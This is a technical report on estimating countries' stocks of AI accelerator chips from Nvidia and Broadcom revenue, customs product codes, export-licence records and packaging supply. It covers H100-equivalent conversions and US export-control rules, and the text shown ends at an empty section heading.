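# Estimating national stocks of AI accelerators from customs statistics, export-licence records and company sales figures

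## What is being counted, and who records it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip designed for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Google's TPU. These chips multiply large grids of numbers far faster than ordinary processors can, and nearly all advanced AI work runs on them. By May 2026 the world's accelerators had the computing power of around 20 million Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Each country's share is harder to determine because no government publishes a full count of the accelerators on its territory. Analysts therefore estimate it from records that companies, customs offices and licensing agencies keep for other purposes.

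The main reason to estimate a national stock is to judge export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that without a credible number officials can judge the policy only on hunches. Its own estimate for China had a 90 per cent range equivalent to 1.8 to 4.8 million H100s, which still leaves officials with a lot of uncertainty. The other reason is international agreements. A treaty might cap a country's share of world computing capacity, or require it to report once its share passed some level. The parties would then have to agree on a count, and an error that is acceptable in research might lead them to misjudge whether a country had crossed a legal threshold.

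Any count also needs a rule for which chips qualify. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) accepted any chip in an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware. For other chips, they looked for low-precision number formats, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory, and a record of use in training a notable model. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, instead defines its scope by company, covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Two estimates can therefore differ because they count different chips, even if neither contains an error.

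### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the die and supply it with data, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Most of that memory comes from South Korea. At a packaging plant, TSMC joins the die and memory on a shared base to make the finished chip, using a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Huawei's Ascend chips are the large exception to this route, since Huawei develops them in China and sells nearly all to Chinese customers.

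Before a finished chip can be used, an assembler mounts it on a circuit board, fits several boards into a server, and stacks the servers in a rack with cabling and power supplies. Much of this assembly for the American market happens in Taiwan and Mexico. Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* reports that Mexico supplies about a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods, a broad category that includes cooling and electrical equipment as well as computers. The racks then go to data centres, most often in the United States, which had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. China had 15 per cent, though the dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

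The earliest useful record is the chip designer's revenue. Nvidia does not regularly disclose how many chips of each model it sells, so an analyst has to estimate the number from revenue and prices. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this customer may be a server assembler. Nvidia can therefore record a chip as sold when the chip still has to go through a factory, be shipped by sea or air, and wait for weeks or months.

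Customs offices make the next records, one at each border. An entry typically gives the goods' value, weight, partner country and product code from the international Harmonized System, and often a quantity. Importers declare the article that arrives, not the parts inside it. According to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025), the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, yet it reports only $40 billion of chip imports a year. Miller estimates that about another $50 billion, net, enters inside phones, computers and other goods. An accelerator can leave Taiwan as an integrated circuit and enter the United States from Mexico as part of a computer. Some chips even cross the same border twice, because American factories send them abroad for packaging and then bring them home. Adding up border crossings therefore counts some chips more than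 once.

For some destinations, the exporter also needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. A licence file records a named recipient and the quantity the exporter is authorised to send, which is not necessarily the quantity shipped. An application is weaker evidence still, because it records only a request. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without action. Counting those applications as shipments would have overstated South-East Asia's stock by more than a million chips.

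The data-centre operator is the last to record the chips and has the best information, including equipment lists and electricity readings. Outsiders can sometimes learn how much power a site uses and estimate the number of chips from that. Every chip has a thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw for long, and Epoch AI finds that a whole site draws about twice the combined thermal design power of its chips. xAI's Colossus, the largest system in the world in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s, at 700 watts each. That makes 140 megawatts for the chips and 280 for the site, close to the 300 megawatts that Pilz and colleagues give. They also estimated power partly from hardware specifications, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be. The calculation also requires knowing the chip model, because a megawatt of old accelerators does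 much less computing than a megawatt of new ones. Most operators keep their equipment lists private. Malaysia may become an exception, as its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Location, ownership and use

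A count of China's chips can cover the chips located in China, the chips Chinese companies own, or the chips Chinese companies use. These totals differ because companies rent computing power across borders. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle, an American cloud company with a data centre at Batam in Indonesia, cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026. Under a lease like that at a site like Batam, the chips would be counted in Indonesia by location, in the United States by ownership and in China by use.

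In this report, a national stock means the accelerators physically present in a country on a given date, whoever owns or uses them. Published figures often measure something else. Epoch AI's ownership data assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not the laboratory that runs models on them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's heaviest users, own very few chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers Epoch AI's separate estimate of use. ChinaTalk's range for China, quoted above, is not a national stock either, because it adds chips that Chinese firms rent abroad to those inside the country. The rented part is also the least certain. ChinaTalk put it at more than a third of China's computing power in April 2026, but by November a new model had lowered the estimate to about a fifth.

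| Record | Where the chips are | Who owns them | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's accounts | Weak evidence; the immediate customer may be an assembler in another country | Partial evidence, where the company or its large buyers disclose purchases | None |
| Customs statistics | Good evidence of openly declared arrivals and departures | None; published tables carry no company names | None |
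| Export-licence files | Intended destination only | Intended recipient only | Some evidence, from statements about end use |
| Operator's records | The best evidence, site by site | Usually good evidence | Good evidence in customer contracts, which are rarely public |

American law now draws the same distinctions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary of a BIS rule of November 2026, describes remote access as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting them. The rule applies a test of use: an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere abroad that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It also applies a test of location, requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,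 Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion from the location test for recipients with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter reports the transaction. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For people who estimate stocks, these records may matter more than the restrictions, because hardly any official record has so far covered use.

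Customs and export-control sources can define "country" differently. UN trade statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories and count a chip sent from one to the other as an export, but US export-control law treats the two as one. An analyst who compares licence files with customs tables has to choose one definition and adjust the other source to fit.

### The stock equation

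The records come together in a piece of bookkeeping:

> stock at the end of a period = stock at the start + domestic production + imports − re-exports − retirements + unrecorded net inflow

*Domestic production* means finished accelerators that a country makes and keeps. Taiwan exports most of the accelerators it makes, so an analyst must first subtract those exports. *Imports* should include accelerators that arrive inside servers, whatever the product code on the declaration. *Re-exports* are goods that enter and leave a country without substantial change. The analyst must also subtract imported chips that leave inside locally assembled servers, which re-export tables may miss. For example, a server that a Mexican plant builds around a Taiwanese chip may count as a Mexican product. *Retirements* are chips that owners scrap or permanently take out of service. *Unrecorded net inflow* is whatever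 entered the country without a truthful record, chiefly through smuggling, minus anything that left in the same way.

A hypothetical country starts the year with 100,000 H100-equivalents. During the year it makes 10,000, imports 60,000, re-exports 15,000 and retires 5,000, which gives a recorded year-end stock of 150,000. If smuggling added between 2,000 and 30,000, the actual stock is between 152,000 and 180,000, and refining the customs work will not narrow that range.

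The equation excludes chips that the country's companies rent abroad. Those chips are part of the stock of the country where they are located, so adding them here would count them twice in any world total.

Nobody measured the opening stock either, but rapid growth in sales reduces the effect of errors in it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Had sales always grown at that pace, the most recent two years would account for 84 per cent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5²), and an error of 25 per cent in the older stock would shift the total by only 4 per cent. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales database for much the same reason. This reasoning applies to the world as a whole and to any country whose purchases grow as fast as the world's. Where export controls have held purchases back,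 older chips make up more of the stock, so errors about them affect the total more.

### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ too much for a plain count of chips to mean a great deal. Analysts therefore convert each model into H100-equivalents, or H100e, by the formula

> H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the size of the numbers in the calculation. AI developers now use 8-bit numbers widely. For chips that do not support them, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

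Suppose a shipment holds 10,000 B200s and 50,000 H20s. The B200, a recent Nvidia model, counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules, counts as about 0.15. The B200s then contribute 25,000 H100e and the H20s 7,500, so the H20s make up five-sixths of the chips but less than a quarter of the capacity. Actual purchases show a similar gap. China bought nearly thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, an earlier export model, but got less than twice the computing power from them, according to Epoch AI figures cited by ChinaTalk.

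The BIS rule of November 2026 uses a closely related unit. Its threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit size of the numbers. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 points, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

Both units are based on a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed, which it may not reach if it has to wait for data. The H20 has unusually fast memory for its modest arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, the running of finished models, even though it scores less than a sixth as much. H100e also leaves out the amount of memory, which varies between chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* gives 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's B300 and 141 for the H200. The unit doesn't account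 for the links between chips either, and a large model depends on these when it runs across many chips.

Epoch AI has tried to measure some of this with an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model works through long documents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the results, puts the capacity of one GB300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at eight times that of an H200, a far wider gap than in 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's 8-bit capacity in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity on the index. A country with mostly older chips would therefore have a smaller share of the world total on the index than in H100e, and the parties to an agreement about shares would have good reason to disagree about which unit to use. The index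 does not account for how mature a chip's software is, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

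## Estimating world supply from company sales and production

The chips in all countries, plus those in transit or storage, must equal the chips ever made minus those scrapped. A national estimate therefore starts from world supply. Suppose the world holds 20 million H100e, and good evidence places 15 million of them in the United States and 3 million in other countries outside China. China can then have at most 2 million. If an analyst estimates from customs data that China has 4 million, at least one of these figures is wrong, though not necessarily the one for China.

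Company accounts are also better suited to estimating the world total than the stock of any one country. Nvidia records each chip sale once, and the chip stays in the world total whether the buyer keeps it, re-exports it or smuggles it. Most of the difficulty in counting a national stock is in working out where chips went, which doesn't affect the world total.

### From revenue to chips

The fullest public estimate of the total is Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the computing power in it, according to Epoch AI, and for each family of Nvidia chips the calculation is

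> units = compute revenue × share that is hardware × the family's share of sales ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports compute revenue every quarter. Its data-centre division took in $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025, of which $102.3 billion came from "compute" and the rest from networking equipment, such as cables and switches. Compute includes a little software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database treats 95 to 99 per cent of it as hardware.

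Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip families mainly by using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. They said, for example, that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. For the H20, Epoch AI relies partly on Nvidia's revenue from China, which was about 13 per cent of the total in 2024. It rounds minor products such as the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, down to zero, which slightly inflates the counts of the other chips.

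Prices are the weakest input. Nvidia negotiates them privately, and press reports mix the price of a single chip with the price per chip of a whole server. An eight-chip H100 server costs 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone, according to one estimate of the cost of parts. Reported H100 prices run from about $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, set slightly high to allow for the complete servers Nvidia sells.

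### One quarter, worked through

The quarter from November 2024 to January 2025 is a good example because Nvidia was selling three very different chip families and gave a dollar figure for the newest, Blackwell. Blackwell brought in $11 billion, about a third of compute revenue, so compute revenue was about $33 billion. If 97 per cent of that was hardware, hardware revenue was $32 billion. The H20, at 13 per cent of compute revenue, accounts for $4.3 billion. Subtracting Blackwell and the H20 from hardware revenue leaves $16.7 billion for the H100 and H200, which Epoch AI counts together. The prices below are the geometric means of Epoch AI's ranges.

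| Chip family | Revenue | Price per chip | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 296,000 | 2.5 | 739,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $16.7 billion | $28,200 | 592,000 | 1 | 592,000 |
| H20 | $4.3 billion | $12,200 | 352,000 | 0.15 | 53,000 |
| Total | $32.0 billion | | 1,240,000 | | 1,384,000 |

Epoch AI lists 201,000 B200s for October to December 2024. About two of those three months fall within Nvidia's quarter, and two-thirds of the quarter's 296,000 is 197,000, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Both figures depend on the same prices, so their agreement confirms only the arithmetic.

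Because price is in the denominator, the estimate changes more if the true price is below the assumed one than if it is above it by the same percentage. If every true price was 20 per cent above the assumed one, Nvidia sold 1.03 million chips, 17 per cent fewer than the table shows. If every true price was 20 per cent below, it sold 1.55 million, or 25 per cent more. The H100e total changes in the same proportions, to 1.15 million or 1.73 million. An error in one chip's price can have a much smaller effect. If only the H20's price was 20 per cent too high, the table is missing 88,000 chips but just 13,000 H100e, about 1 per cent of the total.

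Errors in dividing revenue between chip families can push estimates of chip numbers and computing power in opposite directions. At these prices, a billion dollars bought about 67,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) as B200s, 35,000 as H100s or 12,000 as H20s. An analyst who wrongly attributes a billion dollars of Blackwell revenue to the H100 will therefore overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their computing power.

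Epoch AI combines these uncertainties by Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each price and share from its range, calculates the number of units, and repeats this many times. The published range covers the middle 90 per cent of the results. For H100s and H200s sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024, the median is 681,000 and the range is 580,000 to 797,000. Epoch AI says most ranges in its database are wider, extending a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

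Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to test the method. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 per cent too low, which is more than rounding can explain. The model's total is about 10.7 million H100e, 7 per cent below the total of 11.5 million based on Nvidia's figures.

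That is a fairly good result, although the Hopper half is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a bug had made the code use higher prices than intended. When fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back almost to where it had started. The model's Hopper count therefore matches Huang's partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model to match. Huang's revenue figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, but Epoch AI's division of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion.

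### The world total and its growth

When Epoch AI released the database, the total was more than 15 million H100e, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. Sales in 2025 were more than 10 million H100e.

At the 2.5-fold annual growth mentioned earlier, the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived in volume, it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. An older page of the database gives growth in total capacity of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which overstates the current pace because it includes the 2023 surge. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the latest year. At that pace, May's total of around 20 million H100e would have grown to about 32 million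 by November. This extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its July quarter, so the current pace may reflect a lull between generations.

The total leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi line and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips together make up less than 10 per cent of world capacity. It bases this on fairly light research into each company and on the reasonable assumption that a designer as large as AMD would have been noticed.

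### Chips that companies design for themselves

The method is less reliable for companies that disclose less. AMD sells its accelerators openly, as Nvidia does, but reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. The most useful figure is AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in revenue in 2024. For most quarters, Epoch AI has to estimate AMD's accelerator revenue first.

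Google's TPUs had no open-market price for most of the period, and Google does not disclose how many it buys. Broadcom, an American chip company, produces the physical design from Google's design and places the orders with TSMC, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion in revenue from AI chips in its 2024 financial year. Its executives said custom accelerators made up 65 to 70 per cent of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other large customer, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

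To get a price, Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make (the die, the memory, the packaging and the board) and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

> price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

By this estimate, the TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays about $4,100 for it. Broadcom's margin is plausibly between 50 and 65 per cent. At those margins, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 to $2,860, so the estimated unit count could vary by 43 per cent even if the production cost were known exactly.

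The mix of models is even less certain, since Google reveals little about which TPUs it is making. In January 2026, on expert advice, Epoch AI revised its model to assume that Google switches production quickly between generations. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 per cent and their estimated computing power by 36 per cent. The database's TPU count is therefore more reliable than its estimate of TPU computing power, which national shares depend on.

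TPUs are also becoming too important to estimate this loosely. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s and double the capacity shipped in the previous quarter. Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for about 90 per cent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2025, but Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects Anthropic to become its largest customer for such chips in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Google and Broadcom have decided to sell TPUs directly to Anthropic and others, so an analyst who estimates TPU numbers from Google's spending alone will miss a growing number of them.

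Estimates can be far off when there is no revenue to work from, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two Amazon sites serving Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2s. The paper's guess that this was about half of all Trainium2s gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", well below that range. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites had about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, or some 70 per cent of the total, so the paper had overestimated both the number at these sites and the number elsewhere.

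A better figure was already available. The bank Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s in 2025, but You and colleagues had set this aside because it seemed too low. Adding the roughly 300,000 from 2024 to the lower end of the forecast gives 1.4 million, which is exactly Amazon's number. The correction cut Epoch AI's world estimate of 15 million H100e by about 730,000, or 5 per cent. It cut the estimate for the United States by a larger share, since most of the chips removed would presumably have been there.

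### Packaging and memory as a check

Morgan Stanley's forecast worked because nobody can make an accelerator without certain scarce inputs. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components database applies the same idea to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together. It takes the number of chips from the sales database, works out the wafers, packaging and memory that they needed, and compares the result with what the world's factories could supply. For packaging, the sum is

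> CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

Chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the components database assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the quarter before. It also has to add chips that Nvidia made but couldn't sell, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s blocked by an export ban in April 2025.

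In 2025 the four AI chip designers used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 per cent of its advanced wafers. Wafer production is therefore little use for checking estimates of accelerator supply, because phones and laptops use the same wafers. Apple alone probably takes more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

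The supply of memory and packaging limits how many chips the four companies could have made. If they had made 20 per cent more chips of the same kinds than Epoch AI estimates, they would have needed 108 per cent of the world's memory and 104 per cent of the packaging. If they had made 20 per cent fewer, they would have used 72 per cent of the memory, and other buyers or idle capacity could easily account for the rest. The comparison therefore gives some assurance that the estimated world total isn't far too low, but hardly any that it isn't too high.

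The limit is also approximate, because nobody publishes full supply figures either. Industry reports put TSMC's packaging capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the chance that its modelled demand for 2025 exceeds the world's supply at around 5 per cent for memory and close to zero for packaging, and advises trusting annual figures over quarterly ones. Some quarterly results do match known events. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of memory that the four designers' chips could not account for rose to about 38 per cent, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory ahead of new American export controls.

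### Nvidia's revenue by country

Nvidia's annual reports break down revenue by country, but the breakdown is a poor guide to how the world supply of accelerators is divided among countries because it is based on customers' billing addresses. In the report for the year to January 2025, Singapore accounts for $23.7 billion, or 18 per cent of the company's revenue, yet Nvidia disclosed that shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent of revenue. It explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, while the goods almost always go elsewhere.

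Goods worth at least $21 billion therefore appear under a country they never entered, and the table does not show where they went. If these purchases had the same mix as Nvidia's total sales, about $16.5 billion was for compute, enough to buy nearly 600,000 H100s.

A company could base such a table on billing address, shipping destination or customer headquarters, and the same order can be counted under a different country each way. Suppose the Singapore office of a Chinese company orders chips for a data centre in Malaysia, and Nvidia delivers them to a server maker in Taiwan. The sale is counted under Singapore by billing address, Taiwan by shipping destination and China by customer headquarters. None of these methods counts it under Malaysia, where the chips end up. If a company changes its method from one year to the next, billions of dollars in sales can shift between countries in the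 table even if the chips go to the same places, so any comparison across years has to start by checking the note beneath each table for the method used.

A sharp fall in the table's China row after a new export control is good evidence that Nvidia's open sales to customers billed there fell. The row's level is also informative, so Epoch AI can use it to help estimate H20 sales. But the row covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and leaves out whatever Chinese companies buy through offices abroad and whatever smugglers bring in. The table is a poor guide to where the world's accelerators physically are, and it doesn't cover TPUs or Trainium chips.

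### Chips made where they are used

An accelerator that stays in the country where it was made does not appear in import records. China is the most important case. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and instead weighs other analysts' estimates, which differ widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. Bernstein, an investment research company, expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000.

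Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. Together these equal 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, because it reflects confidence in one analyst more than the state of the evidence. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 H100e, and the Commerce Department's come to about 155,000 at most, assuming every chip was a 910C. Both are below the range.

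Part of the disagreement may be about which chips count as Chinese. Huawei relied on dies from TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its controls, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The origin of the die doesn't matter for a national stock. An accelerator that Huawei finished in China belongs under domestic production, and an analyst who also counts its imported die as an accelerator will count the same chip twice.

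Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is far easier to count because its annual report gives the number of chips sold. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for use outside data centres, a number it infers from their revenue. This leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators at roughly 0.26 H100e each, or about 29,000 H100e in total, compared with Huawei's 530,000. Together the two companies supplied at most 6 per cent of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025, but a much larger share of what China acquired.

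The problem is newer in the United States. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that Foxconn and Wistron, two Taiwanese manufacturers, would build AI supercomputers in Texas, and that October it presented the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's plant in Arizona. How much of this production is missing from import records depends on which steps take place in the United States. If TSMC makes the wafer in Arizona but packages the chip in Taiwan, the finished accelerator still arrives as an import, and adding it as domestic production would count it twice. If an assembler in Texas builds a server around an imported chip, customs will record a chip or a circuit board, and an analyst who looks only for imported computers will miss it.

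The import record disappears altogether only when packaging also moves to the United States. For this reason, Epoch AI's database of chip imports adds domestic production to the customs data. It is safest to count an accelerator as domestic production in the country where it is packaged, because the dies and memory first become a working chip there. This rule is unnecessary for the world total, because the designer's sales include the chip wherever it is made.

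## Finding accelerators in customs tables

Most countries neither make nor package accelerators, so nearly every accelerator in their stock was imported. If the importer declared it, the declaration carries a product code from the Harmonized System (HS), a list that the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly every country uses. The HS has no separate code for AI chips, which share codes with ordinary servers, gaming cards and the processors in household appliances, so an analyst has to estimate how much of each code's total is AI hardware.

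### How the codes work

A customs code becomes more specific from left to right. In 8471.50, the first two digits give the chapter (84, machinery), the first four give the heading (8471, "automatic data processing machines", the customs term for computers) and all six give the subheading (processing units). Countries share these six digits and can add more of their own. The United States uses ten in all and Taiwan eleven, but international trade data usually stop at six.

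Customs subheadings sort computer hardware by form and function, for example as a circuit, a part or a complete machine. They don't distinguish hardware by speed, so a $30,000 accelerator can share a code with a $1 controller chip. Most AI hardware falls under five subheadings.

| Code | Goods covered | AI hardware | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged accelerators not yet on a board | Processors for phones, cars, PCs and appliances |
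| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards | Motherboards, memory modules, gaming cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers, and whole racks of them | Ordinary servers, very small computers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Baseboards that carry several linked accelerators | Adapters, control units and other add-on devices |
| 8471.49 | Computers presented as complete systems | Few AI machines | Desktop computers sold with a screen and keyboard |

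Import figures for the processor code, 8542.31, are of very little use for tracking AI chips. World imports under it fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, the year the H100 arrived in volume, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026). A slump in orders for ordinary chips outweighed whatever AI added. The code is also a poor guide to where AI chips end up, because bare chips go to the countries that assemble electronics. Vietnam imported $17.9 billion under it in 2023, compared with $14.8 billion for the United States. Complete servers generally travel under 8471.50, so OEC is mistaken in using 8471.80 to measure server imports.

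The code for complete systems, 8471.49, normally excludes AI servers. Customs rules treat a computer as a "system" only if it arrives with an input unit and an output unit, such as a keyboard and a screen, and AI servers usually come with neither.

### One accelerator under several codes

An accelerator that leaves the packaging plant on its own is an integrated circuit and falls under code 8542.31. Once a factory mounts it on a board, it usually counts as a computer part, under 8473.30. In January 2026 the US Court of International Trade ruled on such a board, an Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining card built around the GA100, the chip design also used in Nvidia's A100 accelerator. The importer argued for 8473.30, and the government argued for 8543.90, which covers parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. The court chose 8473.30 (Wang 2026, *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*). If the government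 had won, an analyst who searched only the computer codes would have missed boards like this one.

Adding components can change the code again. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021) classified a motherboard as a part, under 8473.30. But the agency classified a server board that already had two processors and memory as a processing unit, under 8471.50. Even importers can get the code wrong. One company proposed 8473.30 for an AI accelerator chassis imported without its processors, and the agency rejected it.

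Once accelerators are in servers, the customs code may stay the same even when the servers are combined into larger units. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) deals with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that a factory in Mexico assembles from Taiwanese trays. Each tray holds four accelerators and enters Mexico under 8471.50. The factory fits 18 trays into a rack with cooling, power and network equipment, and the rack enters the United States under the same code. One unit in a customs table can therefore contain 4 accelerators or 72. The agency also ruled that the rack's origin for special duties is still Taiwan, because the work in Mexico does not turn the trays into a new product. A table arranged by origin may therefore list the rack under Taiwan even though it arrived from Mexico.

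### The Federal Reserve's grouping

Because the hardware moves between codes, adding several codes together is safer. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a 2026 note by De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, combines 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. It leaves out 8542.31 because that code mixes AI chips with so many others, and 8471.30 because it covers laptops.

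Trade between Taiwan and the United States shows why the three codes should be considered together. The table gives totals for January to July 2025, summed from the monthly figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

| Code | US imports from Taiwan, as the US recorded them | Taiwan's exports to the US, as Taiwan recorded them |
|---|---|---|
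| 8471.50 | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 8471.80 | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Total | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

Taiwan recorded nearly four times as much as the United States under 8471.80, but their totals across all three codes are within 4 per cent of each other. The two countries evidently file much of the same hardware under different codes, so an estimate based on 8471.80 alone would depend heavily on which country's table the analyst used.

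The grouping still contains a lot of ordinary computer hardware. World imports under the three codes were $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65 per cent more than a year earlier. They were already $139 billion in the first half of 2022, before the AI boom. If ordinary trade has stayed at that level, it makes up about half of the 2025 figure. The world total also counts a tray twice if it enters Mexico and then the United States inside a rack. The grouping is therefore better for following changes in AI hardware trade than for measuring its size.

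Other groupings are much broader. The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related products has about 100 lines, according to de Soyres and colleagues, and runs from raw silicon and chipmaking equipment to finished servers. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, found that AI-related goods made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. Compute hardware was about half of that, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026) counts all integrated circuits and computers, which gives exports of $1.55 trillion for 2024. The Federal Reserve's three codes come to $393 billion of imports for the same year. World Trade Atlas acknowledges that its codes cannot separate accelerators from other chips.

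### Narrowing the data

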